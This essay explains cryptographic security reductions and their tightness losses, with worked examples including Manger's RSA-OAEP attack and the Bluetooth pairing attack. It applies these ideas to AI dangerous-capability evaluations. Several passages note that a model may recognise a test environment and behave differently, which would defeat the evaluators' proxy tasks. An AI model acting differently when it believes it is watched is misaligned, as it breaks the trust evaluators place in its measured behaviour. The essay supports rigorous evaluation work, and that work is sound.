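As with Rabin's scheme, a comparison between an AI threat task and a proxy task holds only for the access that the evaluators assumed. Suppose they argue that any model able to complete the threat task alone would pass the proxy. A criminal could give the hardest step to a more capable system, or to a contractor who doesn't know what the work is for, and a model that fails the proxy may then be able to do the rest.

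### The solver is the reduction plus the attacker

In the example with 77, the attacker only returned a square root, and we used it to find the factors. In Villar's notation, A is the attacker, R is the reduction, and R[A] is the solver they form together. Rabin proved that if A finds roots, then R[A] factors. It follows that if R[A] can't factor, A can't find roots. But A's failure to factor 77 on its own wouldn't show that it can't find roots.

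An AI model that can do the threat task can still fail the proxy on its own, because the proxy also requires the reduction R. Suppose the threat task is finding roots and the proxy is factoring. If the harness contains R, a program draws r, queries the model, computes the greatest common divisor and tries again if that fails. Otherwise, the model has to supply R itself.

The evaluators can test whether the model can supply the reduction R by giving it a tool that returns correct square roots and seeing whether it can factor with it. They can build this tool because they know the factors of their test numbers. If the model can't factor even with the tool, its failure at the proxy is no evidence about whether it can find roots. The equivalent in a cyber evaluation is to give the model a working way into a test server and check whether it can complete the rest of the proxy task.

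A subtler problem also arises when one model plays both parts, because the success probability of one half depends on the attacker not knowing r. If the model picks r = 10 and then looks for a root of 23, the obvious answer is 10. The greatest common divisor is then 77, which gives no new information, however many times the model repeats the process. The harness should therefore send the root request to a fresh copy of the model without r in its context.

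A harness built on R has to present the model with an imitation of the threat task. In Rabin's reduction this imitation is provably perfect, but an imitation of a company's network rarely is. A model that recognises the imitation as a test may behave differently, so R[A] can fail even though A is capable.

### Black-box access and rewinding

Rabin's reduction needs only black-box access to the attacker, meaning that it uses only the attacker's inputs and outputs, so it works regardless of what happens inside the attacker. Canetti, in *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*, sorts reductions by how much access they need. The least demanding run the attacker once, from beginning to end. More demanding ones reset it and run it again, and the most demanding need its code.

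Rewinding means resetting an attacker to an earlier point in a conversation and then continuing differently. The discrete logarithm problem from the previous section gives a small example. Someone wants to prove that she knows which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7, without revealing that it is the third. In Claus Schnorr's method, she picks a random k, say 4, and sends the remainder of 3⁴, which is 4. The checker replies with a random number c. She answers with s = k + 3c, reduced modulo 6 because the remainders repeat every six powers, and the checker verifies the answer from public values. For c = 1 the answer is 1, and for c = 2 it is 4. A single answer reveals nothing about the secret, because k was random.

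Suppose that an impostor can pass this check. We run him until he has sent his first message, reply with c = 1, and record his answer of 1. Then we rewind him to just after his first message, reply with c = 2, and record his answer of 4. The difference between the answers is 3, the secret power. So we can use anyone who reliably passes the check to find the discrete logarithm, provided we can rewind him.

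### Attackers that remember

We can rewind an ordinary program by copying its memory, but we can't return a person to an earlier state of mind. We generally can't rewind a quantum computer either, because measuring its state alters it and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Chan and colleagues asked which reductions still work without any assumption about what kind of machine the attacker is. Their attacker is an ordinary program that communicates with "Nature", an entity that has a memory and possibly unlimited computing power, and that nobody can rewind or restart. A universal reduction has to work with any such Nature.

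This would fail if Nature could help the attacker win once and then never again. Chan and colleagues therefore consider only attackers that win robustly, keeping their success probability in a new game whatever messages Nature has already received. Ordinary reductions that run the attacker once, without rewinding it, all carry over, including those for Lamport's signatures and several standard encryption constructions.

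Reductions that reuse the attacker can fail. Andrew Yao proved, roughly, that if a function is somewhat hard to invert, then inverting many outputs at once is much harder. His reduction puts the value y that it must invert at a random place in a list of n values, fills the other places with outputs whose inputs it knows, and asks the attacker to invert the whole list. If the attacker fails, the reduction makes a new list with y in another random place, and repeats this until the attacker succeeds.

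Chan and colleagues constructed an attacker that defeats this reduction. It remembers every value it has seen and rejects any list that contains one of them. It also rejects each new value with probability 1/n. On fresh lists of n = 20 values, it succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But every list that Yao's reduction sends contains y, so the attacker rejects all of them after the first, and the solver gets only one real attempt. Chan and colleagues also proved that for this construction no universal reduction that treats the function as a black box can do noticeably better than the attacker's own success rate.

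The reduction works again if the solver can disguise y so that it looks new on each call, which is possible for some functions. In Rabin's reduction, the fresh r disguises the square but not N. If an attacker remembered N and refused to work on it twice, we would get only one call and a one-half chance of factoring N.

Weaker forms of memory cause fewer problems for a reduction. If the attacker's behaviour depends only on the last k messages it received and on how many it has received, the solver can send k meaningless messages so that the content of earlier ones no longer affects it. This is enough for a large class of reductions that fix all their questions in advance, including Yao's. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, Chan and colleagues also require the attacker's behaviour to be independent of the number of messages.

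Evaluators who run a model on their own servers can copy it with its whole conversation and restart it from any point. They can't do this with an agent that has already sent emails or changed files on machines they don't control, a hosted system that keeps a memory between sessions, or a person working with a model. If a harness relies on repeated attempts from the same starting point, any of these might be able to do the threat task and still fail the proxy task.

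### Knowing an attack and knowing that one exists

Some reductions prove that a solver exists without showing how to build one. Villar calls such a proof non-constructive, and hash functions illustrate why it may be worthless.

A hash function converts a message of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash, which people use to stand in for the message. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. There are more messages than hashes, so collisions must exist. For any collision, there is a tiny program that prints it, so every hash function has a fast collision-finding program. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that when cryptographers call the hash function SHA-512 collision-resistant, they mean that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows such a program.

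The usual solution is to define a large family of hash functions and pick one at random, so that no program can have a collision for it stored in advance. Rogaway objects that designers of real hash functions don't do this, and he prefers to change the theorem instead. The traditional theorem has the form "if a fast attacker on the scheme exists, then a fast collision-finder exists", which is trivially true because a fast collision-finder exists for any fixed hash function. Rogaway's version is that anyone who knows a fast attacker on the scheme also knows a fast collision-finder, because the proof gives an explicit procedure for converting one into the other. A stronger version requires only that the person can use the attacker, even without knowing how it works.

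One of Rogaway's examples is the common practice of hashing a message and then signing the hash. Suppose that a forger, after seeing signatures on some messages, forges one on a new message with probability 10%. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the forger has found a collision. Otherwise, it has forged a signature on a new hash, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Rogaway gives an explicit solver for each case, and their success probabilities add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them succeeds at least 5% of the time. Therefore, if nobody can find collisions or break the underlying scheme, nobody can forge signatures at that rate.

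Rogaway argues that this kind of theorem is also more useful in practice. If a century passes before anyone learns to factor huge numbers, a signature scheme with an explicit reduction from factoring is safe from forgery for that century. Canetti similarly imagines a proof that P equals NP which gives no algorithm, so that a fast factoring method exists but nobody knows it. Schemes with explicit reductions from factoring would be as good as before. For Canetti, the cryptographer proves the transformation itself, which holds unconditionally. He says that some reductions have "holes" because they need outside information that nobody knows how to compute.

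Inability arguments run into the same difficulty as hash functions. For any text, there is a prompt that gets a model to print it, such as an instruction to repeat the text, followed by the text. So when a developer claims that no prompt could make a model output instructions for a weapon, the claim has to mean that nobody who lacks the instructions could find such a prompt with realistic effort. The previous section considered a definition on which a model can do a task if it succeeds with some efficient procedure wrapped around it. That definition needs a similar restriction, because a wrapper could already contain the answer. Evaluators should count only wrappers that someone could write without already being able to do the task. They also need a way of converting threat ability into proxy success that they can run, because knowing only that one exists is of little use to them.

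### When there is no attacker to run

Cryptographers normally prove theorems about hypothetical attackers. *Introduction to Security Reduction* observes that a cryptographer cannot convince people by demonstrating a reduction, because there is no attacker to plug into it. Cryptographers have to rely on theoretical analysis instead.

We can sometimes partly demonstrate a reduction by using a stand-in for the attacker. For N = 77 we know the primes, so we can play the attacker ourselves, using Rabin's formula to find a square root modulo each prime. For 23, the formula gives 4 modulo 7 and 1 modulo 11, and the number below 77 that leaves both remainders is 67. With r = 10, whose square is 23 modulo 77, the greatest common divisor of 67 − 10 and 77 is 1, so the attempt fails. With r = 32, which has the same square modulo 77, the greatest common divisor of 67 − 32 and 77 is 7, a factor of N.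 Trying many values of r would confirm that the procedure succeeds about half the time with this stand-in. To show that it works with other attackers, we need the argument about the four roots.

Evaluators can also use a human expert who could carry out the threat task as a stand-in for a capable attacker. The expert attempts the proxy task in the same harness as the model, and if the expert fails, something is wrong with the proxy or the harness. But the expert is only one example of a capable attacker, and a model might do the threat task differently.

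The absence of capable models also makes the comparison trivially true. If no existing model can do the threat task, then none can do it and fail the proxy, even if the proxy is something absurd, like winning a chess game without a queen. To be useful, the comparison has to cover models that don't exist yet and, above all, the model under test, whose ability is in question. The evaluators need to know that if this model could do the threat task, it would pass the proxy.

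Rabin's reduction supports a claim of this kind because the proof does not depend on how the attacker finds its roots. It covers methods that nobody has invented, and it would cover an AI model that found roots in a way its developers could not explain. By contrast, evaluators who reason from a list of possible routes to the harm can draw conclusions only about those routes.

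## Tightness: how much strength a reduction loses

A reduction usually builds a solver that is weaker than the attacker it uses. Rabin's solver succeeds half as often as its root-finder, and the solver for Lamport's signatures on 256-bit messages may succeed only 1/512 as often as the forger. A reduction is tight if it loses little of the attacker's strength. Tightness determines how long a key must be for a proof to guarantee anything about it. In an inability argument, it determines how much a model's failures at the proxy task limit its chances at the threat task.

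### Concrete security

Suppose an attacker runs for time t and breaks a scheme with probability s, and a reduction turns it into a solver that runs for time t′ and succeeds with probability s′. The attacker's work is t/s, roughly the time it would need to succeed once if it kept trying. The solver's work is t′/s′. The loss factor L is the solver's work divided by the attacker's, or t′s/(ts′), which Koblitz and Menezes (2019) call the tightness gap in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*.

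Cryptographers say a scheme has 128 bits of security if breaking it takes at least 2¹²⁸ work. Suppose the reference problem has 128 bits of security and the reduction's loss factor L is 2⁴⁰. An attacker who could break the scheme with less than 2⁸⁸ work would then give a solver for the reference problem that takes less than 2¹²⁸ work, contradicting the assumption, so the scheme has at least 88 bits. It may have more, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

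A theorem that only describes what happens as keys grow can be useless at real key sizes because of a loss it doesn't state. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo N. Theorists had proved that it could safely output a number of bits per squaring that grows with log log N, and some people took this to mean 9 bits for a 768-bit N. When they put these numbers into one of the best concrete proofs, Koblitz and Menezes found that its guarantee covered no attackers, because it applied only to running times below a huge negative number.

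### Full-domain-hash signatures

The owner of an RSA key publishes a number N and an exponent, say 7. Anyone can raise a number to the 7th power modulo N, but as far as anyone knows, only someone who knows N's prime factors can take 7th roots modulo N of numbers that others choose. In the full-domain-hash scheme, the owner signs a message by hashing it to a number between 0 and N − 1 and publishing that number's 7th root. The reference problem is to find the 7th root of a given random number y.

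The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random and assumes that the forger can evaluate it only by asking. The reduction can therefore choose the hash values itself, as long as they look random. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, examined how much such a proof loses. The original reduction works like this:

1. Guess which of the forger's hash requests concerns the message that it will eventually forge, and answer that request with y.
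2. For every other message, pick a random x and answer with x⁷. If the forger asks for a signature on that message, return x.
3. If the guess was right, the forged signature is the 7th root of y.

If the forger makes q_h hash requests, the guess is right about once in q_h attempts, so L is about q_h.

*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) gives a tighter proof, in which the reduction hides y in many of the hash values it returns to the forger. With N = 77 and y = 31, for example, the reduction might pick x = 2. Since 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 51 after division by 77, it multiplies 31 by 51, which leaves 41, and returns 41 as the hash value. If the forger signs that message, the signature is 6, the 7th root of 41. Dividing 6 by x gives 3, and 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 31, so 3 is the 7th root of y that the reduction needs.

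The reduction can't sign messages whose hash contains y, so it must not disguise y in too many hash answers. Let q_s be the number of signatures the forger requests. If the reduction disguises y in one answer out of every q_s + 1, it can sign all the requested messages with probability about 37%. The forged message then contains y with probability 1/(q_s + 1). The product of these probabilities is about 1/(2.7 × q_s), so the reduction loses a factor of about 2.7 × q_s.

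This is a large improvement because the forger can compute as many hashes as its own machines allow, but needs the owner to produce each signature. Suppose it makes 2⁶⁰ hash requests and 2³⁰ signature requests, and we want 128 bits of security. The lengths below assume that finding roots is as hard as factoring. They come from the usual estimate for the fastest known factoring method, scaled so that a 3,072-bit N has 128 bits of security.

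| Proof | Loss factor | Bits needed from the reference problem | Length of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight proof | 1 | 128 | 3,072 |
| Coron | about 2³¹ | 159 | about 5,000 |
| Bellare and Rogaway's original reduction | 2⁶⁰ | 188 | about 7,300 |

Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so signing takes about 4 times as long with the 5,000-bit key as with the 3,072-bit one, and about 13 times as long with the 7,300-bit key.

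Bellare and Rogaway made the proof tight by changing the scheme. In their PSS signatures, the signer mixes a random string, called a salt, into each message before hashing. The reduction chooses the salt when it signs, so it can have the root ready for every signature it gives out and put y into all the other hash answers. It no longer has to guess. Signing still takes one RSA operation plus some hashing. For a tight proof, the salt must have at least log₂ q_s bits, which is 30 in this example.

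### A loss that an attacker can use

A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, so that a recipient with the same key can check where the message came from. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) considers many pairs of people who use the same kind of code, each pair with its own key. The natural proof turns an attacker on n pairs into an attacker on one. As in the proof for Lamport's signatures, it assigns the unknown key to a random position, here one of the n pairs, and generates the other keys itself. If the attacker forges a tag for one of the pairs, the chance that this pair has the unknown key is 1/n, so the loss factor is n.

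Chatterjee et al. found an attack on n users that is n times faster than the best general attack on a single user. It works because most message authentication codes are deterministic, so the same key and message always give the same tag. The attacker gets each user's tag on one fixed message and stores the tags in a table. It then guesses keys, computes the tag each guess gives for that message, and looks it up in the table. With 80-bit keys and 2²⁰ users (about a million), each guess matches some user's key with probability 2²⁰/2⁸⁰, so the attacker expects to find a key after about 2⁶⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰. A designer who chose 80-bit keys from the single-user proof would get 20 bits less security than intended. Longer keys solve the problem. Making every tag depend on a value that differs between users also solves it, because the attacker can then check a guess against only one user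 at a time.

*Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) calculates the total loss for HMAC, the most popular way of building a message authentication code from a hash function, when people use it to derive keys. It assumes 2³⁰ requests, messages of up to 2²⁵ blocks and 2²⁵ users. The losses multiply to 2⁸⁰, which leaves 48 bits of guaranteed security with the old hash function MD5 and 80 bits with SHA-1. By the same arithmetic, SHA-256 keeps 176 bits, so the loss does no harm. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because an attack Krzysztof Pietrzak found on a close relative of HMAC matches the loss from message length and number of requests.

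### Lattice problems

Many schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret list of n numbers from linear equations whose right-hand sides each contain a small random error. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for typical instances of this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in the hardest lattices. This is a worst-case to average-case reduction, like the random shift for discrete logarithms, but it connects two different problems.

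Regev's theorem uses "efficient" to mean polynomial time. Chatterjee, Koblitz and their co-authors found no published figure for its loss, so they worked it out from the proof. With Regev's proposed parameters, the solver calls the attacker about n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂) times. Here nᶜ is the number of equations the attacker receives, 1/n^d₁ is the fraction of secrets on which it works, and 1/n^d₂ is its advantage over guessing. They took n = 1,024 and c = 1, and set both d₁ and d₂ to 12.8, which makes the fraction and the advantage each 2⁻¹²⁸. The loss is then n^50.4, or 2⁵⁰⁴.

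The fastest known quantum algorithm for finding the shortest vector in a lattice of that dimension takes roughly 2²⁹³ steps. Even an attacker that broke the scheme in a single step would therefore give a solver far slower than existing methods, so such an attacker could exist without contradicting current beliefs about lattices. The scheme may still be secure, but Regev's theorem gives no numerical reason to think so for these parameters.

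A larger n would help, because the running time of the known algorithms grows exponentially with n, while the loss grows only as a power of n. By the same arithmetic, an n of about 2,300 would rule out attackers that run for 2¹²⁸ steps. That estimate is optimistic, because Regev's reference problem requires only fairly short vectors, which are easier to find than the shortest.

### Losing memory instead of time

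A reduction may preserve both time and success probability but still need far more memory than the attacker. The full-domain-hash reduction has to give the same answer if the forger asks for the same hash twice, and the obvious way to do this is to keep a table of its answers. For 2⁶⁰ requests and a 3,072-bit N, the table would take up about 440 exabytes, even if the forger needed only a laptop's memory.

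A reduction's memory use matters when extra memory makes the reference problem easier. The fastest known methods for finding short lattice vectors store enormous lists, and methods that need little memory are much slower. If a reduction turns an attacker that uses little memory into a solver that finds short vectors quickly but needs a huge table, the solver may be no better than existing methods, so the attacker could exist without contradicting the assumption that the problem is hard. A memory-tight reduction avoids this by using about as much memory as the attacker. In the full-domain-hash case, the reduction can compute each x from the message with a short secret key and recompute it when needed instead of storing a table.

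An AI model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The model might carry out a threat task in many short sessions that each fit in this window. If a harness converts that ability into proxy success only when the model keeps a record of all the sessions in its window, the model can fail the proxy task because the record doesn't fit.

### Proving that no tight reduction exists

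Researchers who can't find a tight proof sometimes prove that there isn't one. They use a meta-reduction, which is a procedure that plays the part of the attacker against the reduction. In 2002 Coron used one to argue that a loss of about q_s is unavoidable for full-domain-hash signatures. In outline, suppose we have a reduction R that runs the forger once:

1. We pretend to be the forger and ask R to sign a series of messages.
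2. We rewind R to an earlier point, ask it to sign a different message m, and keep the signature.
3. We rewind R again, continue the original conversation, and present the signature on m as our forgery.

Each message has exactly one valid signature, so a real forger would have produced the same one. R therefore solves the reference problem without a forger. If the problem is hard, this can't happen, so R must usually be unable to sign m in step 2. But if R can't sign a large share of messages, it will get stuck when a real forger asks for q_s signatures. The best compromise is for R to be unable to sign about one message in q_s, as in Coron's own reduction.

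The argument depends on signatures being unique. *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, by Kakvi and Kiltz, shows that Coron's result holds only if the underlying function is certified, meaning that anyone can check from the public key that every number has exactly one root. Without that check, R could supply a bad key under which a message has several signatures, and our pretend forgery might differ from a real one. The random salt in PSS also gives each message many signatures, which is why a tight proof for PSS is possible.

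In *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs*, Morgan, Pass and Shi (2020) extended the method to message authentication codes with many users, where the attacker can obtain the keys of users it chooses and must then forge a tag for one of the others. They proved that for any deterministic code that keeps no internal counter, a black-box reduction from a standard assumption must lose a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of users. For a million users that is about 1,000, ignoring constants, while the guessing proof loses a factor of a million. The smallest achievable loss could be anywhere between the two. Their proof doesn't require unique keys, because their attacker first requests many tags from every user, and two keys that agree on enough random messages will almost certainly agree on the next one too.

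The result does not cover randomised schemes. Other researchers had already built a signature scheme whose loss doesn't depend on the number of users, by randomising the signing step. But designers avoid randomness in codes that computers apply constantly, because good random numbers are hard to generate reliably.

The tightness of a reduction can depend on how people use the scheme. One example is BBS signatures, which let people prove facts about a credential without revealing the rest of it. An earlier security proof for BBS loses a factor equal to the number of signatures issued. For a typical 256-bit group and 2⁶⁴ signatures, that proof guarantees 64 bits of security, whereas a tight one would guarantee 96. In *Tight Security for BBS Signatures*, Chairattana-Apirom, Hofheinz and Tessaro (2026) found a tight proof for the case in which the signer signs each message at most once. They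 also proved that if messages can repeat, no reduction of the usual algebraic type that runs the attacker once can avoid a loss proportional to the number of signatures.

The earlier proof had to guess which of the issued signatures the forger would build on. The new reduction doesn't need to guess, because it can use a forgery built on any given signature with a probability of at least 37%. However, it relies on a reference problem about ten times as large. The tight proof covers the version of BBS in a draft internet standard, which derives the signer's random choice from the message, so that signing the same message again gives the same signature. Earlier work had shown that any attack on the reference problem also breaks BBS, so nobody can prove a better guarantee than 96 bits from these parameters.

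### Whether a loose proof is still evidence

Some cryptographers defend loose proofs as evidence about a scheme's design. Chatterjee, Koblitz and their co-authors quote an anonymous reviewer who called such proofs "powerful qualitative indicators of security". Regev's proof gives this view some support, because its condition on the random errors matched a real danger despite the loss of 2⁵⁰⁴. The proof needs the errors to be larger than a certain size, and six years later Arora and Ge found an attack that is much faster than the usual ones when the errors are smaller.

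Some losses also seem harmless. In Boneh and Franklin's identity-based encryption, where a person's name serves as the public key, part of the loss comes from the attacker's requests for other people's decryption keys. Chatterjee, Koblitz and their co-authors, who are mostly critical of loose proofs, argue that these requests are useless because an attacker could make equivalent key pairs itself. Koblitz and Menezes earlier made a similar argument about RSA full-domain-hash signatures.

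The objection is that the size of a loss does not show whether it is harmless. Koblitz and Menezes list four possible explanations. Someone may find a tighter proof, a tight proof may exist under a stronger assumption, or there may be a convincing informal argument that the loss has no practical effect. The fourth is that an attack exists, as it did for message authentication codes. They call this the "nightmare scenario" and think that nobody should dismiss a large loss until they have ruled it out. The stream cipher QUAD, which generates a random-looking sequence to hide a message, had a loose proof based on an NP-hard problem. Yang and colleagues later broke the cipher at one published parameter size and the underlying problem at another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing at a third.

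The proofs for authentication codes and for full-domain-hash signatures both lose strength because the reduction has to guess what the attacker will target. Being free to target any user helps an attacker on authentication codes, but no known attack on the signatures benefits from being free to choose the message. So a loose proof is good evidence against the kinds of attack it describes, but weak evidence about exactly how much work an attack takes. The safe policy is to make up for the loss with longer keys. Chatterjee, Koblitz and their co-authors (2016) knew of no standardised protocol that had fully done so, presumably because longer keys are slower.

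### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a model succeeds at one attempt at the threat task with probability p, and the evaluators can show that it would then pass one run of the proxy with probability at least p/L − e. L is the loss factor. The term e allows for flaws in the imitation, such as the chance that the model recognises the test environment and behaves differently. If testing shows that the model passes the proxy with probability at most u, then p/L − e can't be more than u, and so

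p ≤ L(u + e).

Evaluators can estimate u by repeated testing. A model that passes 1% of the time would fail 300 independent runs in a row with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a model succeeds in none of 300 runs, they can say with 95% confidence that u is about 1% at most. The bound on the threat task then depends on L and e:

| L | e | u | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
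| 20 | 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

The same 300 failures support a strong claim in the first row and no claim in the last. The fourth row supposes that evaluators could test forever and prove that the model never passes. The bound would still be 20%, because more testing reduces u but not e. If e is 1% and L is 20, evaluators would do better to improve the imitation than to run more tests.

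A loss of 20 could arise from guessing, as in cryptography. Suppose a company's network has twenty equally good ways in, and the evaluators have copied only one of them into the proxy. If a model would break into the real network with probability p, and is equally likely to use any of the twenty, it passes the proxy with probability about p/20. Coron's remedy works here too, since evaluators who build ten of the ways in reduce L from 20 to 2. But if the model favours a route that the proxy lacks, it may never pass, and no finite L is large enough. The reduction for full-domain-hash signatures avoids this problem because the forger sees no difference between the messages, and so cannot favour the ones that are useless to the reduction.

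Making up for a loss is much harder for evaluators than for cryptographers. The work needed to break a scheme grows very quickly with key length, so a cryptographer can make up for a loss of 2³¹ by lengthening an RSA key from 3,072 to 5,000 bits. An evaluator with L = 20 and e = 0 needs about 6,000 failed runs to get the bound on p back down to 1%, twenty times as many as with L = 1.

The bound on p also holds only if the runs are long enough for both the threat task and the conversion, and if the evaluators' prompts and tools are as good as a criminal's.

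### Repeated attempts

A bound of 1% on a single attempt may give little protection, because people who misuse a model can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A similar problem arises in cryptography when a system has many users and the attacker wins by breaking any one of them. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, evaluators would have to bound p at about 0.05%. That takes nearly 6,000 runs without a success when L = 1 and there is no imitation error, and twenty times as many when L = 20.

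Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose a model always succeeds at breaking into 1% of companies and always fails at the rest. A criminal who attacks one random company 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but one who attacks 100 random companies once each has a 63% chance. Anyone making a safety claim should therefore state how many attempts it allows and whether the attacker can change targets. Evaluators should also test against different targets, since 300 runs against one test server may only show that this server is hard to break into.

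If the model or its user learns from each failure, the total risk is higher than the risk calculated for independent attempts. For other threats, the difficulty of checking an answer limits how many attempts are useful. A burglar knows at once whether a door has opened, but an amateur with 100 recipes for a pathogen, of which one is correct, may have no way to tell which one it is.

### Estimating the loss for a real proxy

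The designers of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, derived a formula for the loss L in converting one AI task to another. But nobody can yet derive L for a proxy task that AI developers use in a safety case. Cryptographers derive L from a proof that covers every attacker, but evaluators don't have such a proof and would have to estimate L by experiment.

One way to estimate L is to give the model the missing ability and measure how often it passes the proxy. That ability could come from the previous section's tool that returns correct square roots, or from a working way into a test server. If a model with such help passes in 15 of 60 runs, its pass rate is 25%, or at least about 16% after allowing for chance, so L is at most about 6 for this model with this kind of help. A model that found its own way in might do so differently, and then do better or worse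 on the rest of the proxy.

Evaluators can also compare the two tasks directly when a version of the threat task is safe to run, such as breaking into a complete network that they own. They could test many models on both tasks and divide each model's success rate on the threat task, p, by its pass rate on the proxy. An inability argument needs the largest of these ratios, because an average would hide a model that is good at the threat task and poor at the proxy. A new model with a different mix of skills could still exceed the largest ratio measured.

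The most severe check would be to try to make L large. Evaluators could train a model to do the full task on their own network, while steering it away from the methods that the proxy measures, and then test it on the proxy. If it completes the full task in half of its attempts and passes the proxy in 1%, then L is at least 50. Like the attack on message authentication codes, such a model would show that the loss is real. Failing to produce one would be some evidence that L is small, and the evidence would be stronger the harder the evaluators had tried.

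## What the proof assumes about the attacker and the world

Even a tight proof limits only the attacker that the security game describes. A real attacker doesn't have to follow the game's rules. He may be satisfied with a result that isn't a win in the game, or use information that isn't available in it.

### What counts as a win

In the strictest definition for signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, the attacker wins by forging a signature on any message at all. A weaker definition requires a forgery on a message fixed in advance. RSA signatures without hashing show the difference. Suppose the public modulus is 77 and the public exponent is 7. An attacker can pick 2 as a signature and raise it to the 7th power to get 128, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77, so 2 is a valid signature on the message 51. This forgery counts as a break only under the strict definition,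 because the attacker had no control over the message, which may be meaningless.

If the attacker can also request a signature, he can use the arithmetic of Coron's reduction to forge one on a message of his choice. For example, to forge a signature on 31, he asks the owner to sign 41, the remainder when 31 × 51 is divided by 77. The owner returns 6, and the attacker divides it by 2 to get 3, the signature on 31.

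A meaningless forgery can do harm in some applications. For instance, if people use the scheme to sign randomly generated keys, any number could be a usable key. Designers can't foresee every use, so cryptographers prefer to count every forgery as a break.

### Error messages and timing

The security of an encryption scheme depends heavily on what the attacker can get decrypted. An attacker who can request decryptions can break Rabin's scheme. The standard game for encryption therefore gives the attacker a service that decrypts anything except the ciphertext (encrypted message) under attack. The service returns only "invalid" for malformed ciphertexts.

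RSA-OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway designed in 1994, mixes a message with random data and scrambles it before the RSA step. Their original proof had a gap, but by 2001 other cryptographers had proved that the scheme is secure in this game if RSA is hard to invert and the hash functions behave randomly. That year, James Manger published an attack on the version in PKCS #1, the main industry standard for RSA.

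Software that follows the standard makes two checks after the RSA step. It first checks that the decrypted number is small enough to be a scrambled message, then unscrambles it and checks the format. An attacker who can tell which check failed learns whether the number was below a known limit, which is enough to recover the message.

Suppose the public number is 77, the exponent is 7 and the limit is 16, and the attacker has intercepted an encryption of 5. Working modulo 77, he can double the hidden number by multiplying the ciphertext by 2⁷, and he can multiply the hidden number by anything else in the same way.

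1. He doubles the hidden number. The result, 10, passes the first check. He then quadruples it, and the result, 20, fails. So the hidden number is 4, 5, 6 or 7.
2. He multiplies it by 12. A hidden 7 would give 84, which leaves 7 and passes. The check fails, so the number isn't 7.
3. He multiplies it by 14. A hidden 6 would also give 84 and pass. The check fails again.
4. He multiplies it by 16. A hidden 4 would give 64 and fail, but 5 gives 80, which leaves 3 and passes. The number is 5.

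Manger's attack needs slightly more than one request per bit of the RSA modulus, or about 1,100 requests for the 1,024-bit keys common at the time.

The standard had warned programmers to return the same error message in both cases. But the second check involves hashing and the first does not, so a server may answer sooner when the first check fails. Cryptographers call leaks through timing, power use or other physical effects of a computation side channels. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device takes for private-key operations can reveal the key. The proof for RSA-OAEP does not cover side-channel attacks, because in its game the attacker gets the same uninformative answer for either failure and cannot measure how long it takes.

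### A proof and an attack for Bluetooth pairing

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Both devices start from the same public point. Each picks a secret number, adds the point to itself that many times, and sends the result as its public key. Each then does the same to the other's public key, using its own secret number. The order of these steps doesn't matter, so both arrive at the same point, and an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute it.

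An attacker who can alter messages between the devices could replace the public keys with his own. To guard against this, both devices in the numeric comparison mode display a six-digit number that depends on the public keys, and the user confirms that the numbers match. The designers wanted such an attacker to have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

Lindell (2009), in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, gave what he called a "rigorous proof" that this mode is secure under suitable assumptions about its cryptographic functions. In 2018 researchers disclosed an attack that defeats it. Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, describe how it works:

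1. The attacker waits until the devices send their public keys, and changes the y-coordinate of each to 0 in transit.
2. A point with y = 0 has an unusual property. Adding it to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero, so any even multiple of it is zero and any odd multiple is the point itself.
3. Each device multiplies the altered point by its secret number. Both secret numbers are even with probability 25%, and then both devices compute zero as their shared secret.
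4. The displayed numbers depend only on the x-coordinates, which the attacker left alone. The numbers match, and the user confirms.

The attacker knows that the shared secret is zero, so he can derive the session keys, read everything the devices send and forge messages. If he also intercepts the later pairing messages, he can handle each device separately, which raises his chance of success to 50%. Otherwise the pairing fails, and a user who tries again gives him another attempt.

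The altered points usually don't lie on the agreed curve, so a device could have detected the attack by checking them against the curve's equation. The specification made this check optional. It offered three defences against an older attack that extracts a device's secret number over many pairings, and most manufacturers chose to change the secret number regularly, which doesn't help against an attack that needs only one pairing. None of the devices Biham and Neumann tested made the check. Vendors later patched their products, and Biham and Neumann (2020) published the attack in final form.

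The proof doesn't cover the attack because it simplifies the protocol. Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that Lindell assumed the protocol computes with the whole curve point, whereas the standard uses only the x-coordinate. If the displayed numbers had depended on the whole point, changing the y-coordinate would almost certainly have made them differ, and the user would have stopped the pairing. So the attack doesn't refute Lindell's theorem, which is about a slightly different protocol.

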